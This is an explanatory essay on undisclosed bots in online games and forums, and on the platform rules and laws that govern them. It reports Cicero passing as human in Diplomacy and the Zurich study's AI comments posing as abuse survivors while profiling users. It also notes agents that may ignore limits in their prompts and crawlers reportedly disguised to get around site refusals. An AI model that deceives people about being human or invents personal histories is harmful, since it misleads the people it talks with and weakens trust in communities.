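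Some people think it doesn't matter who writes the posts on a debating forum. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) wrote that the effect comes from the words and that everyone on the forum uses a pseudonym. Another reader, in a separate exchange, wrote that they would change their mind only if they felt they were talking to a person, since a program's "single Black parent" might be a mixture of stereotypes. Each reader is right about some of what people post. An argument about tax is equally sound whoever wrote it, but a personal story is evidence only if it happened to someone.

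The second premise fails if people already know that bots are present. According to the University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends*, *PUBG* players knew that some of their opponents were bots but couldn't tell which. Such a player is unsure whether a given opponent is a person, and so doesn't believe that it is one.

Unmarked bots can also lead people to mistake humans for bots. Park (2025), in *Games that try to sneak bots into multiplayer matches are automatically trash*, describes friends who play *Fortnite*, a shooting game in which, by his account, bots can make up 90 per cent of a 100-player match. They assume that whoever is shooting at them is a bot and carry on collecting equipment, which often gets them killed when the shooter is human.

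### Players who gained from the bots

Up to 100 players land on a *PUBG* map and fight until one person or team is left. By 2020 regular players had become very good at it. Destructoid's *PUBG is testing Ranked mode on PC and bots aren't invited* quotes the developer's explanation that many newcomers were dying early without a kill, and often without having hurt anyone. On 20 May 2020 the company added weak bots to normal matches on PC, with fewer for better players. It told players about the bots, although NDTV (2020) reported that veterans opposed them. It kept bots out of the new Ranked mode introduced in the same update.

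*Interlopers or Catalysts?* (2026), a study by Zhechao Yang, Qili Wang and Liangfei Qiu in the journal *Information Systems Research*, measured what happened next. The researchers followed 3,798 PC players for 36 weeks, from December 2019 to August 2020. One group consisted of people who met bots and from then on played only matches that contained them. The other group played only matches without bots. The researchers then calculated

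effect = (change among players who met bots) − (change among players who did not)

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, as the lockdowns of that spring may have done. George Mason University's *Fake it until they make it* reports that players who met bots played 49.3 per cent longer each week, in 16.7 per cent more matches, and spent 27.7 per cent more time playing with friends. The effects were strongest among novices. Playing with friends increased most among people who had previously preferred random teammates.

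The direction of these results is more certain than their size. The percentages come from logarithms and, according to the study's *Online Appendices for “Interlopers or Catalysts?”*, are unreliable when some players have weeks with no play. A different method in the same appendices gives a 78 per cent increase in matches instead of 17 per cent. Without logarithms, the gain was about a quarter of a match and two and a half minutes per player per week, so even a large percentage increase here means little extra play.

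The two groups may also have differed in ways that had nothing to do with bots, since players were not assigned to them at random. Some may have avoided bots by choosing the harder Ranked mode, for example. The share of matches played with friends rose by 0.34 in the week players first met a bot, then stayed between about 0.08 and 0.11 above the comparison group for the next eight weeks. The later difference is better evidence than the initial rise, because players have to play a match to meet a bot and so were certain to be active in that first week.

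Yang and her colleagues matched players with similar habits, found no sign that the groups had been drifting apart beforehand, and checked that earlier play did not consistently predict who would meet a bot. They calculated that an unmeasured difference would have to multiply a player's odds of ending up in bot matches by more than 1.7 to cancel the finding on playing time. The simplest explanation is that the bots kept people playing, though a strong preference for casual matches might raise the odds that much.

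The study did not compare labelled bots with unlabelled ones, so it can't show that hiding the bots produced any of the benefit. Yang thinks the disguise matters because a win over an obviously artificial opponent may feel less valuable, but the evidence for this is thin. The researchers measured confidence by the distance from which players killed opponents, and responsibility to the team by how often they helped a teammate to a kill. Weak opponents could improve both figures even if players knew those opponents were bots.

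One of the ten players interviewed, however, was aware of the bots and felt more relaxed in matches with them, "knowing that the AI players are generally less challenging". Players could also look up after a match which opponents had been bots, so any false belief need not have lasted long. A company could settle the question by labelling the bots for half of its players.

If Yang is right that labels would spoil the effect, however, then players would be gaining confidence only because they mistook some wins over bots for wins over people. This would give the company a reason not to disclose the bots, but it would also confirm the first premise, because it would show that players care whether they beat a person or a bot.

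### "Pity wins"

Park mainly objects to games whose makers, unlike those of *PUBG*, do not admit to using bots. In *Marvel Rivals*, a superhero team game from the Chinese company NetEase, players noticed soon after launch that two defeats in a row seemed to lead to a match full of bots. Park tested this and found it was true. The bots had odd names, level 1 accounts and career pages he could not open. NetEase had still not acknowledged them when he wrote. In *Fortnite*, a Reddit user went through the names from more than 10,000 matches in 2021 and found dozens that kept recurring, such as BadDuck51.

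Park calls the use of undisclosed bots dishonest and patronising. It is like letting someone win at chess, which is kind to a child but unwelcome to most adults. He adds that players who mistake a bot match for a real one may learn the wrong lessons from it. The company benefits, because people who overestimate themselves are more likely to keep playing.

The *PUBG* study is only a partial answer to this. Extra playing time is what Park accuses the companies of wanting, and it doesn't prove that players are better off. Extra time with friends is a more convincing benefit.

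Park was writing for a week of columns devoted to complaints, and he gives no figure for how many players agree with him. DBLTAP's *PUBG Corp Responds to Feedback About Bot-filled Matchmaking in Console Games* describes other players protesting in 2020 about matches in which more than half of their opponents were bots. Those players knew about the bots and objected to the number. Park doesn't object to bots in themselves. He praises *Halo Infinite*, *Counter-Strike 2* and several other shooters for labelling theirs and using them only for practice or until enough people join.

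### AlphaStar's volunteers

Researchers have a better excuse than games companies for hiding a bot, because people who know they are facing one may behave differently. In July 2019 Blizzard Entertainment announced in *DeepMind Research on Ladder* that AlphaStar, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, would soon play a small number of ranked matches of the strategy game *StarCraft II* in Europe. Players would face it only if they clicked a button to opt in, and they could change their minds at any time. They would not be told which matches AlphaStar was playing, because DeepMind wanted opponents to use their normal mix of strategies. Losing to AlphaStar would lower a player's rating as usual.

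Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that AlphaStar won 61 of 90 games against high-ranked players. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) places it above 99.8 per cent of active players. Its disguise failed for a while because, after 50 games, some players had noticed three accounts that had each played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. Replays showed those accounts doing things that a person could hardly do. DeepMind then began to switch accounts regularly.

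The volunteers had agreed to a blind trial, and hiding the program better after people had found it kept the trial blind, though it looks bad. The third premise was false in their case because they had accepted not knowing whether an opponent was the program, so misleading them about a particular opponent did not wrong them. DeepMind published the replays afterwards, so people could also see what they had agreed to.

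### Cicero's opponents

Three years later, Meta tested Cicero, a program that plays the game Diplomacy, on people who had given no such agreement. In Diplomacy, seven players try to conquer a map of Europe. They negotiate in private and then all move at once, and they don't have to keep their promises. Success depends on persuading others to cooperate. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes 40 games that Cicero played against 82 people in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Cicero sent 5,277 messages, and its average score was 25.8 per cent, against 12.4 per cent for its opponents.

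No message during a game suggested that anyone thought they were talking to a program. In the chat after a game, one player voiced a suspicion about one of the program's accounts, but nothing came of it. The five-minute turns probably helped the program pass as human, since people in a hurry also make mistakes.

The website told users that it took part in AI research and that certain game modes let them play against AI agents, but nobody told the 82 that they were in such a game. The notice may even have reassured them, because a reader could conclude that the other modes were for people only.

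*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for not telling players that a bot was present. The researchers wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person, and they expected disclosure to make the contest unfair. In an earlier experiment without conversation, several players had said they tried to identify the program so they could attack it.

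AlphaStar's use of volunteers suggests a way around much of this difficulty. Suppose a league announces that an agent will join 4 games in every 100, and only people who accept this may play. Each player has six opponents, so the chance that any particular opponent is the agent is 0.04 ÷ 6, or one in 150. Someone who attacks on a vague suspicion will nearly always be attacking a person. The announcement would still change how some people played, and the league might lose members, but those drawbacks seem acceptable.

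Diplomacy players agree to lies about moves and alliances, but not to every kind of deception, just as poker players accept bluffing but not marked cards. Cicero's defenders could also point out that lying is part of the game, but that doesn't show that players agreed to face an undisclosed bot. Cicero was largely honest about its plans, so its opponents were misled mainly about whether it was human.

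The human players may also have lost points because of the disguise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the Diplomacy AI*, lists it among Cicero's advantages. After a betrayal, a person might want revenge, but Cicero could keep playing for its own best interests, so opponents who recognised it would have known they could betray it more safely. Nobody knows how much of Cicero's margin came from this. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) notes that the original experiment left unclear whether Cicero's success came from its language or its strategy. But Cicero also won a tournament with 21 participants that somebody else would otherwise have won.

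When the research ended, the team told all the participants, asked for permission to publish their conversations, and offered them ways to contact the researchers. This was decent, and it gave people control over their own words, but it came too late for them to choose whether to play.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

The University of Zurich's experiment went much further. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, dates it from November 2024 to March 2025, and The Decoder counts 1,783 comments. Language models wrote the comments that users answered, although the researchers checked each one before posting it.

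Neither the users nor the moderators knew about it, and the community's rules forbade undisclosed AI. The accounts also used false identities, including a man who had survived statutory rape at 15, a counsellor who specialised in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. To tailor the arguments, a second model guessed each poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from what they had written elsewhere on Reddit.

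The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. Their draft found the AI comments three to six times as persuasive as people's, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*. The moderators doubted the design, partly because the researchers had used several models for different parts of the study. Adrian Hon, in *Unauthorised AI Bots on Reddit are Eroding Sociality*, added that many other posters on the forum were probably bots too, which would spoil any measure of how well AI persuades people. If the draft was right, though, users had an even stronger reason to want to know whether they were arguing with a bot.

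The moderators pointed to OpenAI, which had used a downloaded copy of the forum to test how persuasive its models were. That kind of study harms nobody on the forum, but it can't show whether people change their minds in a live discussion, so it could not fully answer the Zurich team's question.

The researchers could still have asked for consent. The moderators said they would have refused, but a Retraction Watch reader argued that expecting a refusal is never an acceptable reason not to seek consent. The same reader cited the philosopher Sissela Bok's argument that a society can agree to a type of secret, such as war plans, without learning the details. Researchers could have asked the forum whether it would accept some deceptive posts for research. AlphaStar's volunteers each gave roughly this kind of consent.

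The case is a poor test of the argument about bots alone, because the invented histories were wrong for a separate reason. A human research assistant who typed the same story about being raped would have deceived people just as badly. Without those stories and the guesses about people's private characteristics, the experiment would have been more like Cicero. Under the four premises, it would still have wronged the users, who had joined a forum with a rule against undisclosed bots.

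Its critics also thought the harm went beyond the people who had answered a bot. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether the forum could do its job if its members no longer trusted that they were talking to people. Nobody has measured the loss of trust, and the moderators must have caused some of it by announcing what had happened. But if they had kept quiet, members would only have kept a trust that was already mistaken.

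Before the experiment, the university's ethics commission told the researchers that it would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, but its advice was not binding. The moderators say that the team later switched to personalised arguments without going back to the commission. The commission later investigated and gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but at first it defended publication, saying the risks were minimal.

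After the moderators went public in April 2025, Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The university told Research Live that the researchers then decided "of their own accord" not to publish (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). Swissinfo reported that a data protection commissioner was concerned about the apparent profiling of users. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with communities beforehand.

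### Notice, marks, answers and exits

"Telling people about bots" can mean at least four things: giving notice that bots may be present, labeling each one, answering honestly when asked, and offering a way to avoid them. People got different ones in different cases.

| Case | Notice | Mark on each bot | Honest answer when asked | Way to avoid bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PUBG* on PC, 2020 | Yes | Only in records after the match | Those records gave one | Yes, Ranked mode |
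| *Marvel Rivals*, as Park describes it | No | No | No, NetEase stayed silent | None reported |
| AlphaStar | Yes | No | Not during the trial | Yes, by not opting in |
| Cicero | Only a general one on the website | No | Not until the research ended | None reported |
| Zurich | No | No | No, the accounts posed as people | No |

People seem to be owed notice wherever bots are present. Giving notice takes little effort, and without it other measures are of little use, since people who don't know there are bots won't ask about them or try to avoid them. The notice has to cover the place where people will meet the bots, which the Diplomacy website's notice failed to do.

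Telling people about bots leads to something like consent only if they can refuse without giving up too much. A *StarCraft II* player who ignored the opt-in button lost nothing. In *PUBG*, players could avoid bots only by joining a mode for competitive players, so beginners who wanted human opponents had to play where they were most likely to be beaten. Beginners, for whom the bots were mainly there, therefore had the least attractive alternative.

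An honest answer to someone who asks whether they are talking to a bot seems like the least a bot owes people. Barry asked Julia directly and got jokes. But in a game, a promise to answer honestly can give the bot away, because a Diplomacy player could ask all six opponents before the first move. A blind trial therefore has to suspend this duty temporarily, which is another reason to get people's agreement first. Without that agreement, an owner whose bot claims to be human when someone sincerely asks is no longer just staying silent but lying.

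Marking individual bots is harder to justify in a shooting game that tells players it uses bots and offers a fair alternative, because players may have accepted not knowing who is who. Marking matters much more where people describe their own lives or rely on what others say about theirs. On a public forum, it is also the only practical way to let people avoid bots. Someone who opts out of meeting bots on r/changemyview will still see the comments bots write to everyone else, and can skip them only if they are marked.

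## Labels, registers and owners who answer for their bots

A mark on the University of Zurich's accounts would not have told readers of r/changemyview who ran them, whether the moderators had agreed to them, or who would answer for the invented histories. Besides a *label* on each bot and a *register* of owners, a host can ask for two other things:

- *Permission* settles where the bot may go and what it may do there.
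- *Liability* makes the owner pay if the bot does harm.

A host can have any of the four without the others. Channel operators who invited an Eggdrop bot in the 1990s gave it permission, though it looked like any other user. In 2009 Linden Lab tried liability without a register. It wanted to stop people from using bots to raise traffic in *Second Life*, but it had no easy way to connect a bot with its operator. According to Engadget (2009), the company aimed its warnings, suspensions and bans at whoever benefited from the traffic, since that person was probably running the bots or paying someone else to.

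This works when the benefit is visible and stays in one place, as traffic does. Even then, a rival could get a shopkeeper into trouble by putting bots in the shop. It also doesn't help against a bot that collects something and takes it elsewhere.

"Pay" usually means losing access. None of the platform rules compared below obliges an owner to compensate anybody.

### Bot mode and the rules on IRC

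Libera.Chat, a volunteer-run IRC network for free and open-source software projects, had introduced *bot mode* by late November 2026. A program uses this setting to mark itself as a bot, and the server then tags each message from the program so that other people's software can show the mark. The network's announcement, *New And Upcoming Features*, signed She, warns that the mode doesn't indicate who is responsible for the bot. The owner has to supply that separately, for example in the "real name" field, which users can look up.

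Channel operators can turn on a matching setting that stops a marked bot from joining unless they have exempted it, and from speaking unless they have given it a status that allows this. A bot can't change its own mark while it is in a channel, so it can't join as a person and declare itself a bot afterwards. A marked bot in such a channel is therefore almost certainly there with the operators' consent, but the setting doesn't stop unmarked bots from joining.

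The duty to name an owner dates from May 2026. *Monthly General Meeting, May 2026* (moonmoon, 2026) reproduces the policy, which passed unanimously. Every bot needs a clear label and an administrator whom people can contact on the network if it malfunctions. A bot cannot be its own administrator or administer another bot, and someone who is unwelcome as a user may not run one.

EsperNet, another IRC network, requires much less. It welcomes well-behaved bots, calls it "advisable" to get permission from a channel's operators, and may remove an abusive bot without warning. It has no general rule that owners must identify themselves. The ICQ-Chat network is much stricter. Under its *Network Bot policy*, last updated in May 2025, the bot and its owner must each have a registered account, the owner's name must be obvious, and the owner must respond promptly to administrators' requests for information.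 The table compares these rules with those of *Second Life* and of Smogon, a Pokémon community discussed below.

| | Label | Owner | Permission | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libera.Chat | Compulsory; bot mode recommended | Identifiable, and reachable on the network | Compulsory for each channel | Removal; the owner may answer for what the bot writes |
| EsperNet | No general rule | No general rule | Advisable | Removal without warning |
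| ICQ-Chat | Bot mode encouraged | Registered and visible | Up to private channels' owners; network game rooms closed to bots | Removal; some bans on an owner extend to the bot |
| *Second Life* | Compulsory declaration | No visible link to the bot | Landowners can refuse declared bots | Suspension or closure of the account |
| Smogon | Details to follow | Compulsory register, announced October 2026 | Playing against bots to be optional | Ban for running an unregistered bot |

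EsperNet's approach spares the owner of a harmless bot any paperwork and lets administrators act against a harmful bot whoever owns it. It works less well when a useful bot breaks. Foner could report Xeglon's faulty accounts only because the bot gave him elthar's name when he asked, and an EsperNet channel has no assurance that its bots will do the same. The channel's operators can remove a broken bot, but they may not be able to find the one person who could repair it.

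Libera.Chat and EsperNet also restrict bots that talk mainly to each other. EsperNet prohibits channels for that purpose, and Libera.Chat's rule of thumb is that a bot should not use the network to relay information that no human is meant to read. The volunteers are reserving the networks' capacity for people. Labels wouldn't help with this, since nobody in such a channel needs to be told that the others are bots.

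### Permission for language models

Libera.Chat's rules are much stricter for bots that use large language models (LLMs). These bots may not join a channel until an operator agrees. A person must make the request and may not have a language model write it. The owner, or someone who has agreed to stand in, must be present in every channel the bot joins. Operators who allow such a bot must say so in the channel's topic or entry message.

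The policy treats any processing of a channel's conversation by a language model as public logging, even if the owner says the model runs on a private computer, because the staff have no good way to check this. The notice in the channel's topic or entry message should reach newcomers on arrival, whereas they had to ask for Julia's song.

An owner may also have to answer for output they did not directly cause, and certainly will if they refused to take reasonable precautions. A user who provokes the output may be responsible as well. Under a rule like this, the Twitter users who provoked Tay could have been banned along with it, and Microsoft could not have put all the blame on them.

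Libera.Chat's staff give no weight to an owner's instructions to the model. If the software would let a model join channels, they assume that it may do so, even if its prompt forbids it. Under the network's FAQ, connections driven by agent software are therefore not allowed if the model could act without a human having started the action. An honest owner who carefully labels such an agent is still in breach. This seems harsh, but the staff cannot inspect every owner's configuration, and they point out that a model able to change its own settings could undo a good one.

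These rules replaced the guidelines on disclosure and permission in *Establishing an etiquette for LLM use on Libera.Chat*. Libera.Chat had asked people to cooperate with those guidelines, but most of them were not network policy. After the binding rules passed, agents built with the programs OpenClaw and Hermes kept arriving. Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* records that several of the agents' administrators had sent emails suggesting they believed the policy did not cover their software. At the meeting, Libera.Chat decided against listing forbidden programs by name because it expected agents and their operators to conclude that any program missing from the list was exempt.

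The same meeting discussed whether to make bot mode compulsory. Some participants thought that a strong recommendation would be unenforceable and that a weakly enforced requirement might be better. Others disliked the idea of deliberately enforcing a rule weakly for years. The meeting put the decision off to January 2027. Of the two, the weakly enforced requirement seems preferable to me as a matter of logic, if not of good manners:

 
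staff who find an unmarked bot can remove it at once, without first having to show that it did any harm. The drawback is that owners will see the rule applied to some bots and not to others.

### *Second Life*'s travelling data collectors

*Second Life* has for years required owners to declare their bots, but a dispute in 2023 was about what the bots did. SL Newser (2023) traces it to January, when a group of accounts called BonnieBots began going from region to region to collect data. Residents complained on the company's forum, in threads with titles such as "Sorry. This is not OK." Modemworld describes a wider concern that bots were gathering information, including data about users, and sending it outside the virtual world.

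A label does little to settle this complaint, because a resident who knows that a visitor is a bot still doesn't know what it is recording or who will read it. Linden Lab's policy has separate rules for privacy. Bots may not get around residents' privacy settings, such as those that hide a person's location, and anyone who takes personal data out of *Second Life* must obey privacy law. The policy also sets other limits on declared bots. One owner's bots may send no more than 5,000 messages a day in total, so the owner can't raise the limit by adding accounts, and no bot may buy land from the company's own mainland.

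In March 2023 Linden Lab gave landowners a setting called deny_bots. Linden Lab's *New Feature* explains that the setting blocks declared bots from a whole estate, except those the owner has put on the access list or made estate managers. Undeclared bots can still enter. One reader of Modemworld doubted that many "copybots", which copy other people's creations, had been declared as bots.

An accident later tested the setting in Bellisseria, an area of homes whose rules ban bots. Linden Lab had turned the setting on there, but it went off in September 2025, apparently on the 11th. Lou Netizen, in *Estate setting "deny_bots" disabled for Belliseria*, reported that only undeclared bots had been present before that date, and that declared bots appeared as well afterwards, including some that roamed the grid. Linden Lab then restored the setting.

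These data come from one resident, without published counts, but the pattern is what both sides of the argument would predict. The setting kept declared bots out, and some owners evidently continued to declare their bots even though they lost access by doing so. It did not stop undeclared bots, which were the only bots left there.

Partial labelling can also mislead people. In *Scripted Agents*, a thread on the company's feedback site, a resident describes conversational bots that have names like those of ordinary residents and don't disclose that they are bots. The resident recognised one only by checking the age of its account and questioning it. Somebody had also asked the resident, who is human, "Are you some kind of bot?" If most bots are labelled, people will reasonably assume that an unlabelled account belongs to a person, which makes it easier for an owner who cheats to pass a bot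 off as human.

Residents disagree about tougher enforcement. In *Solution for Privacy Violating Bots*, RestrainedRaptor Resident complained that Linden Lab still refused to ban the BonnieBots. Another participant disliked bots arriving at the door every day, but worried that a rule against rapid travel would also catch a group of volunteers who teleport from one virtual gym to the next and report what they find.

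Bumping Pixels' proposed register would make it easier to hold owners responsible for their bots. It would link each bot to a main account and show that link on the bot's profile, with a stated purpose such as "Region moderation". The owner would have to pass a short quiz on the rules and have payment details on file. A resident could then complain to the right person, and a banned owner would find it harder to start again. Requiring payment details would also put off some harmless hobbyists, particularly young ones.

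### Smogon's case for a compulsory register

Pokémon Showdown is a free site where people fight Pokémon battles, and Smogon is the community that sets many of its competitive rules. In the forum post *Jaxcalibur*, a developer announced a bot of the same name that had reached first place on one of the site's ranked lists of players, called ladders, within the previous three weeks. Its highest GXE, an estimate of a player's chance of beating a typical opponent, was 95.3 per cent.

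On or about 9 October 2026, a senior staff member called Django posted Smogon's *Initial policy on bots*, which responded to the success of several such programs. It announced a compulsory register and made running an unregistered bot an offence, though the register itself was not yet open. In late November, a notice on Smogon's forum was still sending users to the same thread for the latest news. The policy rests on an argument with three premises:

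1. Nobody can prevent people from building bots.
2. A ban would drive bot developers underground.
3. A register would let the site protect play between humans.

Django argues that bots cannot be prevented, since building one has become much easier and will probably become easier still. The long record of bans in online games supports this if "prevented" means eliminated, but a host that can't eliminate bots may be able to make them rarer. Schools can't prevent all cheating in exams either, but few conclude that they should register cheaters. Django's premise shows only that a ban would be incomplete. Smogon itself bans AI help during tournaments, where it thinks the stakes justify doing so. Anyone who uses it faces an immediate ban under an existing rule against getting advice from others in the middle of a match.

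One objection to bans is that they drive bots underground, and EFnet's bans certainly moved some owners to more permissive servers. The objection is most plausible for people like Jaxcalibur's developer, who wanted others to know about the bot. A ban would remove the reward for being open, and the staff would lose someone who could explain how the bots work. The objection is less plausible for a player who secretly uses a bot to improve a personal rating. That player already hides the bot, because the rating is worth having only if others believe a human earned it.

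*A register protects play between humans.* Smogon plans to use the list to keep bots out of general laddering. It also plans to keep them out of the ratings that qualify players to vote on restricting a Pokémon, and out of the usage counts that determine which division each Pokémon competes in. Suppose, with invented figures, that people put a certain Pokémon on 4 per cent of their teams, and that bots supply 3 per cent of all teams and always include it. Its measured use rises to nearly 7 per cent, even though its use among humans has not changed. If the bots are listed, staff can leave their games out of the count.

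Jaxcalibur would not have distorted this count, because it plays only Random Battles, where the site assigns the teams. But it did take a place at the top of a human ladder.

The protection depends on how many owners register. If bots make up 5 per cent of the players on a ladder, and owners register and withdraw four fifths of them, about 1 per cent of the remaining players are bots. But the owners who don't register may be those whose bots do the most damage, so the harm may fall by less than the number of bots.

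The second and third premises are also in tension. Developers want strong human opponents for their bots, so a register that removes those bots from every ladder gives them a reason to hide. Smogon's policy is that people who want to play against bots should be able to, which leaves room for a separate ladder where willing players meet registered bots. That would give developers most of what they want. Declaring a bot in *Second Life* gives its owner no comparable benefit and bars the bot from some land.

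### The owners who stay off the list

The obvious objection to any register is that people who mean harm will not sign up, as Bellisseria's undeclared bots illustrate. Nino compared *Second Life*'s original declaration to asking law-abiding gun owners to leave their names at the police station.

Defenders reply that a compulsory register makes running an unlisted bot an offence in itself. Staff then need to establish only that an account is a bot and is not on the list, instead of deciding whether it has done something wrong, which the owner can dispute. They also avoid wasting time investigating honest owners, who have already identified themselves.

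Whether the threat works depends on what the owner can lose. Leaving conscience aside, it pays to stay off the register if

g > p × L

where g is what the owner gains by hiding, p is the chance that the host catches the bot, and L is what the penalty costs. If hiding is worth $10 to the owner and the host catches one bot in five, the penalty has to cost more than $50. A developer with years of standing on Smogon's forum might lose that much and more. Someone with a throwaway name on a free site would lose almost nothing, and could be back within minutes. ICQ-Chat raises the cost by applying some bans on an owner to the bot as well, but it can do this only because the owner registered in the first place.

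The reply also assumes that the host can recognise an unregistered bot. A register can't do that for the host, and it makes part of the job harder. In the imaginary game with 2,000 bots, the better detector caught 96 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 98 people. If 1,500 bots register, it flags 480 of the remaining 500, along with the same 98 people. People now make up 17 per cent of the flagged accounts instead of 5. Each flag is therefore weaker evidence that an account is a bot, and a host that treats non-registration as a clear-cut offence will need a decent appeal process.

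Registration puts the burden on bot owners, unlike the constant CAPTCHAs that one player warns against in *Botting in ladder fix*. It therefore seems worth having where most owners are hobbyists with reputations, as on Showdown, though it will do little about determined cheats. It would be nearly useless in a game where farms sell gold, because their business depends on the host not knowing which accounts are bots.

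### What happened to robots.txt

Web crawlers, the programs that fetch pages for search engines, were an early test of voluntary rules for bots. In 1994 Martijn Koster, a Dutch engineer whose site had suffered from a badly behaved crawler, proposed that each website keep a file called robots.txt, which crawlers would read first to learn what was off limits. Koster acknowledged that nobody would enforce this and that some crawlers might not comply.

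According to Leonard, reports of abuse had "plummeted" by the end of 1994, when most crawlers belonged to computer scientists who were willing to cooperate. By the summer of 1995, reports were rising again. Web directories had become valuable, and their owners had begun to suspect competitors of trying to copy them. Alex Cohen, who looked after one directory, found in his records that a crawler had ignored his robots.txt and raced through the site.

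Leonard blamed commercial motives, but he also reported a simpler explanation from Nick Arnett, who worked for a software company, that there were more crawlers. We can't tell from Leonard's account which explanation is right, because he describes the number of complaints and not the proportion of crawlers that misbehaved. If the number of crawlers trebles and the same fraction misbehave, complaints treble too. Companies also had a reason to restrain their crawlers because, as Leonard pointed out, server records would identify a company that overloaded someone's site, and the victim could sue.

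The file is still in use, and compliance is still voluntary. The IETF published the protocol as a formal standard in 2022, with a warning that its rules are not a form of access authorisation. AI companies' demand for text has since revived the argument about commercial motives. In 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, accused the AI search firm Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get around sites that had refused them, which Perplexity disputed. Cloudflare also began to block AI crawlers by default for new customers, so some sites no longer rely on voluntary compliance.

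Robots.txt covers what a crawler may access, so a crawler can obey it and still conceal its owner. The history of robots.txt suggests that voluntary rules work well among people who know one another and gain little by breaking them. Libera.Chat followed a similar course when it moved from etiquette to binding policy, although its newcomers seem to have been confused more often than greedy.

### The law in December 2026

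The main disclosure laws in Europe and California are about labels. They don't entitle a user to the name of a bot's owner, or give a community the right to refuse the bot.

Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires the provider of an AI system, roughly whoever develops it and supplies it under their own name, to design it so that people know they are interacting with AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* gives four conditions, all of which must hold:

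1. The program qualifies as an AI system.
2. Its designers intended a genuine two-way exchange, and not just data collection or automated responses.
3. It communicates directly, without a human in between.
4. It does so with natural persons, meaning human beings.

The duty lapses if the fact is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. It also postponed until 2 February 2027 a requirement about making detection tools work together. Neither delay affects the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI.

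On 20 July the Commission approved its guidelines on Article 50. They are not binding, as Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes, but the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the law.

Many undisclosed bots of the past would fall outside Article 50(1). The Act's definition of an AI system leaves out programs that only carry out rules written by people, so an Eggdrop or a simple gold-farming bot would not qualify. BonnieBots collected data, which by itself is not a two-way exchange. A shooting-game opponent that only runs and fires probably isn't taking part in one either, so the Act seems unlikely to require a company to label bots like those in *PUBG*.

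It does cover game characters that use generative AI to talk with players in real time, according to Chambers' *Same NPC, different rules*, by a lawyer who advises games companies. The article also concludes that what a company must disclose depends partly on who plays the game, including their age. Something obvious to an adult may not be obvious to a child. The law firm Covington, commenting on a draft of the guidelines, reported that AI characters presented as part of a video game may count as obvious, while AI avatars in immersive environments may not. That is close to the difference between a shopkeeper in *World of Warcraft* and an unmarked avatar in *Second Life*.

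William Fry's *Part 1 AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) transparency obligations* lists bots on social networks among the Commission's examples, so the transparency duty can cover an AI that debates with people on a volunteer forum. The duty falls on the AI's provider. Volunteers who only run the forum have no duty under this clause to find and label other people's bots, but they may become the provider of an AI helper if they build and install it themselves, even if they charge nothing.

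The Act also excludes research and purely personal, non-professional activity, as the industry association Video Games Europe (2026) mentions in its comments on the guidelines. The personal exclusion covers people who use an AI system, so someone who runs a company's agent on IRC for fun is probably exempt, but the company must still design the agent to disclose itself. It is less clear whether a hobbyist who writes the whole bot is exempt. The research exclusion might cover a new experiment like Cicero's.

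California's bot law, passed in 2018 and in force since July 2019, is wider in one respect, because it covers any account whose actions are substantially automated, whether or not the program uses AI. It is much narrower in another, because it forbids only using a bot to intentionally mislead a person in California about its artificial identity in order to encourage a commercial sale or purchase or to influence a vote. An owner who clearly discloses the bot does not break the law. The law applies to public websites and applications, which can include a game or a volunteer forum. A bot that posed as a fellow player to sell gold for dollars could break it, but Julia's talk about hockey would not have. The host has no duty under the law to look for offenders.

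A second Californian law, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations and keep up a relationship with the user. An operator must disclose that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for human. The law exempts video game characters only if they are limited to talking about the game and cannot discuss subjects such as self-harm or sex.

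## How far the old bots are a guide to AI agents

Hosts now have to decide which AI agents to admit, and most of their experience is with bots that conversed badly or not at all. Relying on that experience means arguing by analogy:

1. AI agents resemble the old bots in certain ways. Both act through accounts of the kind people use, for instance, and both have an owner whom other users seldom see.
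2. Those features explain what happened with the old bots.
3. Similar things will therefore happen with AI agents.

Gold farmers replaced banned accounts because an account earned more than it cost. A farm run by AI agents should do the same if its accounts are still profitable, however well the agents talk. Barry's courtship of the chatbot Julia is a poorer guide to AI agents, because Julia could pass as human only with someone who didn't expect a program, and GPT-4.5 can also fool people who do expect one.

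Brajeshwar's *IRC Bots to AI Agents* argues that AI agents are cleverer than IRC bots but play the same role. Both are always connected and take over chores, and people come to depend on them, as channel operators did on Eggdrop. The analogy is fair for an assistant that an employer installs in the office chat under its own name. It is less useful for agents that arrive uninvited, and it makes the past sound friendlier than it was. Brajeshwar writes that bots thrived on IRC "because no one stopped them", but EFnet's administrators banned some of them.

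| | Old bots | AI agents | Does the likeness hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill in conversation | Stock replies that passed with unsuspecting people | Can pass with judges who are looking for a program | No |
| Cost per account | Accounts often free; someone had to write, copy or buy the program | Accounts often free; no programming needed, but the owner pays for the model's use | Partly |
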